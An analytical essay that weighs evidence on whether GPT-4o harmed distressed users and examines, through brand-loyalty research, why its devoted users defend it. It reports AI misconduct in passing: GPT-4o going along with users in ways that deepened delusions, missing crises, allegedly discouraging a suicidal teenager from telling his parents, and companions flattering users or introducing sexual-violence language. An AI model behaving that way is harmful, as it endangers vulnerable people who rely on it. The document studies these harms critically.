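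The estimates cover distress among ChatGPT users, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Someone who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake. OpenAI also did not break the figures down by model. GPT-5 had been the default since August, so most of the conversations probably did not involve GPT-4o.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would flag about 800,000 people, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania combined. The system could also miss real cases, which would make the estimate too low. Despite this uncertainty, the estimates show that even a low failure rate could affect many people because ChatGPT has so many users. If it responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of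 suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people.

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was more direct about GPT-4o itself, saying on the October 2025 livestream that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". The Wall Street Journal later reported that company officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to The Decoder. Altman's admission carries some weight because families are suing his company. But it also partly served OpenAI's interest, since concern about safety gave the company a reason to retire an old model that users wanted to keep.

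### Was GPT-4o less safe than its successors?

Tests can compare models more directly, because researchers can send each one the same messages. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious difficulty. They found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The reduction was 39% for other serious mental health problems and 42% for emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

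These results favour GPT-5, but they don't show how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use. OpenAI chose hard conversations and decided which replies counted as undesired. A 52% fall could also be from 40 undesired replies in 100 to about 19, or from four in 100 to about two.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that the model that first replaced GPT-4o may have been an improvement, but still handled most of the hard cases badly by the company's later standards. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But in a later automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version.

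Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran a test independently of OpenAI. They used 14 scripted conversations, in which a user talks about subjects such as grief, loneliness or thoughts of suicide. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, on o4-mini and on GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. Each conversation had ten replies, which made 2,100 in all. An automated judge, itself a language model, scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these three:

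| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Crisis detection (noticing danger and responding suitably) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving some matters to professionals) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |

GPT-4o was the worst of the three models at noticing a crisis and the best at avoiding unsafe advice. Their overall scores did not differ significantly, but there were large gaps in some scripts. In a script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64 for advice safety, against 9.68 for GPT-4o.

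Keeman and Keeman conclude from the empathy scores that users who thought newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy were mistaken about what had changed. This conclusion is less secure than their finding about crises, because all three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which left little room to show a difference that users might feel. They also tested GPT-4o through the API, which may not have been the version that ChatGPT's users knew.

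Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed warmer because its replies varied more and users remembered the occasional brilliant one. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. They reply that o4-mini was mainly for developers, although people could also use it in ChatGPT.

No human experts checked the automated scores, and Michael Keeman's company makes the scoring tool. The result on crisis detection is still fairly credible, because clinicians working with OpenAI also preferred the newer model's replies to people in danger. Both tests measured the quality of replies, and neither tracked what happened to real users.

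### Is there good evidence that chatbots help?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 ChatGPT users by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. If the researchers split the participants evenly, about 327 people used each mode. A trial with groups of that size can usually detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians consider small, but could easily miss a smaller one.

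Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were given. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive tended to be more dependent on it. That is a reason for concern about GPT-4o's most attached users, but it doesn't show that attachment made them worse off.

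The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT relieves loneliness. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary of this trial and a related study, reports that use was associated with less loneliness but also with less socialising and more dependence. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, though, so participants might have become less lonely over those weeks without it. A trial of 981 people also reveals little about rare disasters, because something that happens to one person in 10,000 most likely won't happen to any of them.

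There is better evidence of benefit for a different kind of chatbot. Keeman and Keeman cite a clinical trial in which Woebot, an automated mental health support program, significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. That result makes it plausible that talking to software can help people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o did, since OpenAI built that model for general use.

### Which claims should a reasonable user accept?

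There is good evidence that GPT-4o sometimes responded dangerously to people in distress and handled some crises worse than later models did. OpenAI's clinical reviews and Keeman and Keeman's test both support this, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards sometimes failed. GPT-4o probably also made some vulnerable people worse, given the detailed accounts of delusions and Altman's admission. Some people probably found real comfort in it, although the evidence for lasting benefit is thin.

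People still dispute whether GPT-4o caused any particular death and how many people it harmed. Researchers have not established whether it did more harm than good. These tests compared only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other companies' chatbots.

Supporters are therefore rejecting good evidence when they call GPT-4o safe or say that the only evidence against it is lawsuits, but not when they doubt that it caused a particular death or object to critics presenting the worst cases as typical.

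## How do devoted users answer evidence of harm?

In many replies to safety criticism, devoted users argue about how common the harm is, who is responsible for it, whether critics have exaggerated it, and who should decide what risks an adult may take. They don't dispute that GPT-4o or another chatbot gave dangerous answers. Their arguments can be good even if some of the harm is real, but they can also leave the best evidence unanswered.

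### Rare cases and saved lives

Some people reply that the cases are isolated. One online commenter on a suicide case agreed that ChatGPT's replies had been reckless, but pointed out that about 50,000 people in the United States die by suicide every year and was surprised that the public had not heard of more cases involving chatbots. This is a fair warning against assuming that ChatGPT caused every death of a ChatGPT user. But it doesn't show that the harm is rare, because nobody knows how often it happens.

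We can't learn much about how common harm is by counting lawsuits. OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits by September 2026, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), but 30 of them were new suits over a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Rarity is also a poor excuse for a fault that a company could have fixed. We expect a carmaker to repair faulty brakes even if they fail on only one trip in a million. Later models handled some crises better than GPT-4o did in the same tests, so at least some of GPT-4o's failures were avoidable.

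Other users answer that the model helped them, and some conclude that it saved more people than it hurt. One user, in a post that Lai collected, wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression". *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who was cutting down on alcohol and gave an AI companion much of the credit.

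To make this argument soundly, someone would need comparable estimates of how many people the chatbot helped and how many it harmed, and would have to decide how to weigh a death against comfort for many others. Suppose GPT-4o made 1,000 people less lonely for every person whose delusions it deepened. Some people would accept that trade and others would not, and better data wouldn't settle their disagreement.

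Even a clear net benefit would not show that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o, because users could switch to a newer model. If the newer model comforted people equally well and missed fewer crises, replacing GPT-4o would save lives with little loss to users. Supporters reply that the newer models don't comfort them. In Wu's analysis, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said there was no equivalent alternative. This is a stronger form of the argument, but GPT-4o's readiness to go along with its users may have produced both the comfort and the danger. If so, no company could remove one and fully keep the other.

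### Are the users to blame, or is it a moral panic?

When the chatbot service Character.AI announced in late 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chats, some teenagers blamed the parents who had raised safety concerns, and others blamed the developers or one another. One user quoted in Dupré's *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* wrote, "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers over anything," and thought the ban would never have happened if the others had "interacted with AI normally". An admirer of GPT-4o made a similar argument, conceding that it wasn't the safest model but saying that the people in the reported cases already had problems. OpenAI, which some of the model's defenders distrust, argued much the same thing when it blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT.

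Blaming the user is reasonable if the person understood the risk and could have avoided it, and if the company could not have foreseen what they would do. An adult who knowingly tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions bears some responsibility for the result. The argument is much weaker for a child or for someone losing touch with reality, because what puts them in danger also makes it harder for them to use the chatbot carefully. OpenAI could also foresee that vulnerable people would use ChatGPT, since by its own estimate more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Parents can step in only if they know what is happening, and the Raines allege that GPT-4o discouraged their son from telling them.

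Many devoted users would reject this defence. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, some of whom had complained to companies about a companion's behaviour. One said the lead developer of a companion service would tell people who reported problems that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. When another complained to Replika, a moderator suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. These users think companies blame the user to avoid dealing with complaints.

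Defenders of AI relationships also call the alarm a moral panic, a public fear out of proportion to the threat and usually directed at people who are already looked down on. By early 2026 this view was common among GPT-4o's supporters on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed blamed the stigma on a mistaken belief that AI is evil or that sinister people control it. Another thought critics were uncomfortable with neurodivergent women expressing their sexuality in public and came up with more respectable objections afterwards.

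That may be true of some critics, but their motives don't affect whether GPT-4o missed signs of a crisis. To show that there is a panic, the model's defenders would need evidence that the reaction is out of proportion to the harm. For example, they could show that journalists kept reporting more cases while the rate of harm stayed the same, or that critics treated an adult's harmless chats as being as dangerous as the worst transcripts in the lawsuits. People can also panic about a real danger. British tabloids exaggerated the risks of ecstasy at raves, but some young people did die after taking it.

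### Paternalism and cruelty

Some users object to paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. Lai records that one #Keep4o poster compared the removal of GPT-4o to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". A retired man on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI said, "I can do whatever I damn well please."

The objection is strongest when an adult understands the risk and would bear most of the harm. We let adults climb dangerous mountains, and talking to a chatbot is probably much safer for most people. But this reasoning doesn't cover children, adults whose judgement is impaired by a crisis, or people harmed by someone else's chatbot use. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse OpenAI of playing a role in a massacre, and if they are right, the harm reached people who had made no choice about ChatGPT. And because nobody knows how large the risk is, even a careful adult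 can't weigh it properly.

Some users doubt that OpenAI is sincerely trying to protect them. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed said that the company was using "benevolent paternalism" to present cost-cutting as concern for its users. This could be true, but the same decision can save money and reduce harm. Proof that OpenAI wanted to cut costs would show that its explanation was incomplete, not that GPT-4o was safe.

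Other interviewees objected mainly to how companies protect people. One said that ChatGPT's tone changed when the safety system took over a conversation, and that this felt like a punishment for having a feeling. Another preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which warn users without changing how the chatbot talks. A company could act on these complaints about badly designed protection without giving up on safety.

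Devoted users also accuse their critics of doing harm. "You are making vulnerable, isolated people more vulnerable and isolated," a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI told people who harass users of AI companions. One interviewee in Eom and colleagues' study had received threats of death and rape after posting a screenshot of a conversation with a companion. The interviewee also said that someone had published one woman's personal details and that she had received harassing letters in the post. Some hostility came from inside OpenAI, where a member of the technical staff wrote of GPT-4o in November 2025, "I hope it dies soon". Wu cites the post, which the writer later deleted.

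This is a good argument against harassment, partly because harassment can worsen the dependence that critics worry about. Eom and colleagues found that stigma discouraged users from discussing their companions with outsiders, who might have helped them judge whether the relationship was good for them. As a result, these users relied more on the companies and on other users. Hostility can also bring a forum new members. One person discovered r/MyBoyfriendIsAI through a hateful post elsewhere on Reddit and was relieved to find people with similar experiences.

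The argument that criticism harms users doesn't work against researchers who test a model or parents who sue its maker. Their claims may be true even if they hurt to read, and nobody could warn users of a danger if upsetting them were reason enough to keep quiet. The evidence that criticism harms people is also mostly testimony, like much of the evidence that chatbots do. Anyone who believes users who say critics hurt them can't consistently dismiss people who say a chatbot hurt them just because their accounts are anecdotes.

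### What 1,506 posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI contain

The study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues gives some idea of how often users discuss harm among themselves. Despite its name, the forum welcomes people with AI partners of any gender. It had more than 27,000 members at the time of the study, and they mentioned ChatGPT far more than any other AI service. The researchers collected 1,506 top-ranked posts made between December 2024, when the forum began, and August 2025. Reddit's data service did not give them access to the rest.

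The researchers used software to convert each post into numbers representing its meaning and sort similar posts into six groups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 suggested a title and summary for each group, which the researchers checked. Claude also classified every post on 19 points, such as whether the writer's AI companion had done more good than harm. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5-nano repeat the classification, and the two models agreed only moderately. On points with a single answer, their answers had an average correlation of about 0.52. On points that allowed several labels, both models chose only about half of the labels that at least one of them chose.

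The forum's rules affect what people post there. Moderators ban debate about whether AI is conscious because they think it distracts from the forum's purpose, which is to support people in relationships with AI. They also ban political discussion, exclude minors and require warnings on sensitive material. Outside certain threads, people must write at least 95% of a post themselves. Members are supposed to report hostile comments instead of arguing with them. Someone who regrets an AI relationship could still post about it, but they are unlikely to do so in a forum meant for mutual support, and other members may be less inclined to upvote the post.

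| What Claude found in the post | Share of posts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Clear net benefit to the writer's life | 25.4% | 383 |
| Clear net harm | 3.0% | 45 |
| A mixture of benefit and harm | 2.4% | 36 |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% | 143 |
| Advocacy for wider acceptance of AI relationships | 11.4% | 172 |
| A warning to others about possible risks | 1.9% | 29 |

Posts describing a net benefit outnumber those describing net harm by more than eight to one. But Claude could judge the overall effect in only 30.7% of posts, so the ratio leaves out most of the sample. The sample also consists of popular posts on a supportive forum, which people who were badly harmed may have left or never joined. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI companions help eight people for every one they harm. Similarly, 71% of posts mentioned no harm, but many of them were about something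 else, such as sharing a picture of a companion.

Claude found signs of dependence in about 143 posts but net harm in only about 45, so at least 98 posts showed dependence without being classed as harmful overall. One member described panicking at the thought of losing a companion, and added: "Some might call this emotional dependency (maybe it is), but I don't care." This person accepts much of the critics' description but disagrees about whether it is a problem.

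Replies to critics make up a small part of the forum. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that advocacy and resistance to outside criticism account for 15.43% of the posts about community support, which are 11.62% of the total. That is about 1.8% of all posts, or 27 of them. Claude's figure of 11.4% for advocacy is higher, probably because it includes posts that are mainly about something else, and because people can ask for acceptance without answering a critic.

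Members wrote about as many posts warning others of risks as posts mainly about resisting criticism. The comparison is rough because both numbers are small and come from different methods. But members upvoted some warnings enough to place them among the forum's top posts, which would be surprising if the community refused to hear anything bad about AI companions.

### Users who recognise the harm

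Character.AI planned to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. At the time, it was facing several lawsuits alleging harm to minors, some of whom had died by suicide after long conversations with its chatbots. Many users protested against the ban on the forum r/CharacterAI, but Dupré found that several people who said they were minors welcomed it. One, who had tried to quit and failed, wrote, "Seriously, this app is a drug, it's a disease," and thought that losing access was for the better.

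Another self-described minor reported spending up to 13 hours a day on Character.AI and blamed it for stunted learning and social skills, but also said that it "kinda keeps me alive". Some adults supported the ban in principle, and many had long complained that children made the service worse. Several objected to giving identity documents to a chatbot company, a reasonable privacy concern that has little to do with whether the chats are safe for children.

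Some teenagers had recognised the problem before the ban. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined posts about Character.AI by self-described teenagers. In 40 posts (12.6%), the writers had begun to see their use as unhealthy, and in 36 they asked other users how to stop. Many described quitting for days or weeks and then going back, often when they felt low.

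Reddit users also compare ways of quitting. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) covers 79 entries in which people rated something they had tried. The most common approach was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. People rated this helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. Others tried hobbies, spent more time with people, or looked for another activity that offered something similar to what they had enjoyed in the chats. These people were attached enough to find stopping difficult, but they were not defending the product.

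The 20 people Eom and colleagues interviewed in November 2025 mostly responded differently. They came from Reddit communities about AI companionship and had used companions for four months to five years. Several had experienced or feared serious harm. One said a companion had started using language about sexual violence without warning, which led to lasting nightmares. Another, who supports AI in general, wanted researchers to name addiction as a harm in its own right. A third acknowledged being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT: "I am not blind. I see that I am."

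The interviewees protected themselves in several ways. One man reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and made sure he could always put it down. Another interviewee kept themselves strictly separate from the character they played. Two had noticed that their companions flattered them, and asked for criticism when they wanted it. Some left a particular service but didn't give up AI companionship altogether. One of them deleted a companion after it became persistently sexual.

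The users did not oppose every safety measure. Some supported age limits, though they disagreed about how to enforce them. One user who worked with teenagers expected them to get round any age check. Another accepted intervention when a conversation involved suicide or paedophilia, but not restrictions that would "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

Eom and colleagues recruited people who were still involved, so these interviews can't show how often people who recognise harm decide to stay. They do show that people can know about a risk and still stay. A company that only adds a warning may be telling its most attached users something they already know.

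Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analysed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. The posts gradually shifted from happy accounts of intimacy towards companies' rules, technical problems and real-world consequences. This suggests that users increasingly discussed the same subjects as critics, but they didn't necessarily come to agree with them, since someone can write about a consequence in order to deny it.

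### How common is outright denial?

Nobody has counted how many devoted users deny that their favourite model did any harm. Wu's study of #Keep4o comes closest, since it sorted posts by what they demanded. Of the posts Wu could interpret, about 6.2% objected to unfair descriptions of the model's users or their cause, such as calling the users addicted or delusional, and 10.0% demanded that OpenAI stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including its safety measures. A larger share, 22.2%, wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them.

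None of these demands amounts to denial. A person can believe that GPT-4o harmed someone else and still resent being called delusional. Wu had no category for claims that the model was safe, so such claims could appear anywhere in the data, including among the 52% of posts that demanded nothing. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has not yet tested how reliably it identified the demands.

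People who post are not a representative sample of users either, and Lai warns that they may exaggerate grief or anger for an audience. Each forum also attracts a particular kind of user. #keep4o mostly attracts people who want the model back, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI attracts people who value their AI relationships, and discussions about quitting attract people who wish they could stop. Someone who used GPT-4o for a year, had mixed feelings and moved on probably appears in none of them.

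In the posts and interviews that researchers have studied, devoted users seem to deny harm outright less often than they accept some risk but dispute its size, its cause or what companies should do about it. This evidence comes from a few thousand unusually vocal people, and the many others who used these models may think differently.

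## Is criticism of the model felt as criticism of the self?

Some people who accept that chatbots can be dangerous still argue hard on a chatbot's behalf, possibly because they have built part of their self-image on it. Criticism of the chatbot would then threaten that self-image, and they would defend the chatbot to protect themselves.

This explanation works only if every step holds. Someone could depend on GPT-4o without identifying with it, identify with it without being bothered by a negative news story, or feel hurt by the story and quietly switch to another model. People may also have simpler reasons for defending GPT-4o, such as believing that the criticism is wrong or feeling loyal to a model they regard as a friend. People with any of these motives can write the same post on X. Experiments can distinguish the motives more easily than posts can, but nearly all the relevant experiments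 are about ordinary brands, such as Adidas and Starbucks.

### Do users build their self-image on a model?

Marketing researchers use the term self-brand connection for the degree to which a person uses a brand to express who they are. In The Daily Illini's *University researcher explores how connection to brand affects self-esteem* (2011), marketing professor Tiffany Barnett White explains that liking a brand or using it often isn't enough to form this connection. Someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a day at work may not have one, so heavy use is a poor measure of it.

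Researchers usually measure identification by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves and a company or brand. Einwiller, Fedorikhin and colleagues (2006), in *Enough Is Enough! When Identification No Longer Prevents Negative Corporate Associations*, used eight statements about an investment company, including that being a customer was "part of my sense of who I am" and that the company shared the person's values. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked GPT-4o's users about statements like these and then tested how they respond to safety criticism, so the identity explanation of their behaviour is an inference from research on brands.

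GPT-4o users' own writing offers some hints. The petition signer who called the model a mirror seems to have seen something of themselves in it. But the student who compared GPT-4o to a dead friend was mourning it as someone separate from themselves, and so were many of the posters whom Lai counted as attached to a companion. People can love a friend and defend that friend fiercely without seeing the friend as part of themselves.

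*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. The communities involved asked not to be called "users" because they felt the word made their experiences seem less valid. They evidently care how outsiders describe them. But the survey asked how people saw their companions and what affected the relationship, not how much of their self-image depended on it.

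### Does bad news about a brand hurt its admirers?

For a paper published in 2012, Shirley Cheng, Tiffany Barnett White and Lan Nguyen Chaplin measured people's self-esteem before and after showing them negative information about a favourite brand. People who felt strongly connected to the brand reported lower self-esteem afterwards. The Daily Illini reported that people who felt closely connected to Adidas became more likely to agree with statements such as "I'm not the person I want to be" after reading that its Olympic sponsorship had been a marketing flop.

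This result is striking because a failed sponsorship deal reflects badly on Adidas's marketing department, not on people who wear its shoes. If such mild news can lower an admirer's self-esteem, the claim that a chatbot deepens delusions might well lower the self-esteem of its admirers. However, anyone may feel worse after reading about a teenager's suicide, whatever they think of the chatbot involved. To show that identity was the cause, a researcher would have to find that GPT-4o's admirers felt worse about themselves after reading about GPT-4o than after reading the same story about a different model.

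Critics of GPT-4o often criticise its users too, which makes the users' anger harder to interpret. Calling someone delusional is an insult whether or not they identify with a chatbot, so users' anger at the word is no evidence that criticism of the model hurts them.

Lee and colleagues found that people in AI relationships described companies' new guardrails and withdrawal of models as more disruptive than public opinion, their social circles or the norms of their online communities. This counts somewhat against the idea that outside criticism is what hurts them. But the researchers collected their data between October and December 2025, soon after GPT-5's arrival had upset many of these people. They kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and poor answers, and interviewed 13 people. They also asked about disruption to the relationship, and a newspaper article could make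 someone ashamed of a relationship without disrupting it.

### Do people defend a brand to protect themselves?

Cheng and colleagues also found that people with a strong self-brand connection kept a high opinion of the brand after reading the bad news. They may have known the brand well and thought the news unimportant. To test this explanation, the researchers gave some of them a self-affirmation task, which lets people feel good about themselves for reasons unrelated to the threat, for example by thinking about a value they care about. Those who did the task "lowered their brand evaluations the same as" people with a weak connection, according to the paper's summary, quoted in Gizmodo Australia.

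The task gave people no information about the brand, so any good arguments they had for it would have been just as good afterwards. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research: Brand-conscious consumers take bad news to heart*, Tiffany Barnett White concluded that the defence is "more about the self than the brand". The result is the best evidence for the identity explanation, because neither honest disagreement nor loyalty to a friend should weaken when someone spends a few minutes thinking about something else they value.

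A second team reached a similar result the same year. In *When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat to the Self*, Lisjak, Lee and Gardner (2012) ran four studies of people whose favourite brand came under attack. In one, participants read an editorial criticising Starbucks. Some of those who identified with Starbucks liked it more afterwards, according to Van Camp in *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*. In another, students at Northwestern University first rated the students and professors at their own university and at another on qualities such as intelligence. This gave them a chance to think well of themselves as members of Northwestern, and they no longer rushed to defend Starbucks.

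But among people who identified with a brand, Lisjak and colleagues found this defensiveness only in those with low implicit self-esteem, and only when something had made them think about themselves. Implicit self-esteem is a person's sense of their own worth as measured by indirect tests. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many findings that depend on a combination of conditions, so the two teams' agreement on self-affirmation is more reassuring than the details about who becomes defensive. Neither study examined the self-esteem of people who like GPT-4o.

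In *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity* (2000), Rohini Ahluwalia, Robert Burnkrant and Rao Unnava studied how committed customers defend a brand. According to Einwiller and colleagues' summary, highly committed consumers may dismiss bad publicity by processing it in a biased way. When the study compared replies a company might give, committed customers were more persuaded by the argument that the bad news did little to distinguish the brand from its competitors, while less committed customers responded better to arguments against the news itself.

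That pattern may help explain why devoted users seldom dispute the transcripts. For someone committed to GPT-4o, the most appealing reply would be that every chatbot makes such mistakes. That reply may still be correct, whatever the user's motive for making it, and researchers can check it by giving GPT-4o and other companies' models the same test conversations.

### Leaving quietly and defending in public

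*Why we like the Old Spice guy* (2012) describes research by Katherine White, Jennifer Argo and Jaideep Sengupta on products linked to a social identity, such as being a man or belonging to a particular university. When something threatened that identity, people who saw themselves as closely tied to a group wanted the linked product more, while those who saw themselves as more independent avoided it. If AI users are similar, bad publicity drives some of GPT-4o's admirers away and makes others more devoted. Anyone who studies #Keep4o afterwards will mainly meet the more devoted users and could easily conclude that criticism always backfires.

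In later experiments, White, Stackhouse and Argo (2017) found that people whose identity was threatened chose products that reinforced it when they were conscious of how others saw them. The effect appeared only when other people could see the choice, and only among people who wanted to seem consistent. When those watching were members of their own group, it appeared only in people who identified strongly with the group.

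Posts on X are public, and #Keep4o's members read one another's, so some of them may defend GPT-4o more firmly there than they would in a private conversation. This doesn't mean they are insincere, since politicians and academics also stick to positions they have taken in public. But researchers who want to know what devoted users believe should also ask them in private.

### What happens when the news is very bad?

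Einwiller and colleagues tested how much bad news a person's identification with a company can withstand. They recruited 210 shoppers at a San Diego mall and asked them to imagine inheriting $50,000 already invested with Conscience Funds, a fictitious company. Participants read a leaflet about the company's commitment to socially responsible investing, and the researchers used their answers to the eight statements to divide them at the midpoint into strong and weak identifiers. Each participant then read one of three invented newspaper articles about the company's earnings and rated the company on an 11-point scale.

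| Company's rank among 163 funds | Average rating by weak identifiers | Average rating by strong identifiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82nd (average) | 5.78 | 8.48 | 2.70 |
| 117th (poor) | 4.99 | 6.65 | 1.66 |
| Last | 2.72 | 3.19 | 0.47 |

Einwiller and colleagues conclude that identification protects a company against moderately bad news but not extremely bad news. When the company came last, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. *Moderators of the negativity effect* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2009) found the same limit in a study of a retailer.

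Strong identifiers who read the moderately bad article rated the company 1.83 points lower than those who read the neutral one. For weak identifiers, the difference was only 0.79 points. So strong identifiers seem to have lowered their opinion more in response to bad news, and still thought better of the company than weak identifiers did because they had started so much higher. Someone who still supports GPT-4o after reading about the lawsuits may likewise have lowered their opinion of it a good deal. A survey taken only afterwards can't show whether people resist evidence, because it doesn't measure how far their opinions moved.

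There were some signs of biased reading. On a scale from −5 to +5, strong identifiers rated the moderately bad article's portrayal of the company at −1.25, while weak identifiers rated it at −2.35. But part of the difference may reflect what people wanted from the company. One strong identifier thought it a "good idea to stay with it if I want to support ethical companies". Investors who care about ethics as well as money can admit that returns are poor and still have a reason to keep their shares.

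Customers' commitment to a brand may even hurt the company when a failure is severe. *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment* (2014) combined a laboratory experiment with an analysis of real recalls. Committed customers reacted less negatively than others to minor recalls but more negatively to severe ones.

If AI users behaved like the people in these experiments, many of GPT-4o's strongest admirers should have turned against it when the families sued, because few accusations against a product are graver than contributing to a death. Some may have done so and left the campaign. Others stayed, possibly because they doubted that the model caused the deaths, or because they had much more experience with it than Einwiller's shoppers had with Conscience Funds, which they had known for a few minutes. A year of good conversations gives a person some evidence about GPT-4o, but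 it can't show how the model treated somebody in a crisis. Identification alone doesn't explain why such people would hold out against extremely bad news, because in these studies even strong identification stopped protecting a company when the news was that bad.

It may better explain their anger at OpenAI. *A Coal in the Heart* (Johnson, Matear and Thomson, 2011) studied people who had stopped being customers of a brand. Those whose relationship with the brand had been important to their sense of self were more likely to act against it afterwards, by complaining to third parties or speaking ill of it, and in extreme cases by theft, threats or vandalism. Former customers who had merely trusted the brand and been satisfied with it were less likely to do so. #Keep4o's petitions and paper cranes are at the mild end of this range, and many of its members love the model and feel wronged by OpenAI.

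### Did Festinger's believers really double down?

People who think that evidence only makes believers more stubborn often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group near Chicago around Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the committed members who were together that night kept their faith and began seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Winning converts would ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more plausible when more people share it.

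Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archival papers. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the team fabricated psychic messages. Kelly argues that Riecken and his co-authors knew their central claims were false.

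If Kelly is right, the believers in dissonance theory's most famous case came closer to giving up their belief than to doubling down on it. The theory has other support, but the book is weak support for the claim that evidence can't move devoted people. Even if the book were accurate, it would be a poor comparison with #Keep4o, because Martin's prophecy had a date and everyone could see by the following morning that it had failed. The belief that GPT-4o does more good than harm has had no such test, because the data that could settle it don't exist.

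### Admiring the model and condemning the harm

People can keep admiring someone while accepting that the person did wrong. *Tip of the Hat, Wag of the Finger* (Amit Bhattacharjee, Jonathan Berman and Americus Reed, 2013) reports five laboratory studies and a field study of how people talk about disgraced public figures. Some people excuse the misconduct, for instance by arguing that it wasn't so bad. Others judge the person's performance separately from their morals, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call moral decoupling. A golf fan can condemn Tiger Woods's adultery and still think him a superb golfer. Participants found decoupling easier to justify than making excuses, because it didn't require them to condone the misconduct.

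Moral decoupling lets a user defend GPT-4o without any threat to the self. The user can think, without contradiction, that the model's replies to Adam Raine were indefensible and that it is the best writing partner available. But performance and morality are less clearly separate here than in golf. GPT-4o's good and bad replies may both have come from its readiness to go along with the user, whereas a golfer's adultery doesn't affect his putting.

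Users can more easily separate the model from the company. The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and a devoted user can accept that allegation, blame the company and still want the model back with better safeguards. Researchers who ask only whether someone "supports GPT-4o" would miss this position. They would need to ask separately how useful the model is, how safe it is and how well OpenAI behaved.

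### Does it matter who is criticising?

Self-image is also partly social. Albert Muniz and Thomas O'Guinn (2001) studied brand communities centred on the Ford Bronco, the Macintosh computer and Saab cars. They found that members felt alike, shared rituals and traditions, and felt obliged to one another, as in other communities. Members also defined themselves by what they opposed, which the researchers called oppositional brand loyalty. According to DePaul University (2001), where Muniz taught, this was especially strong among Macintosh users, who were fervently hostile to PCs.

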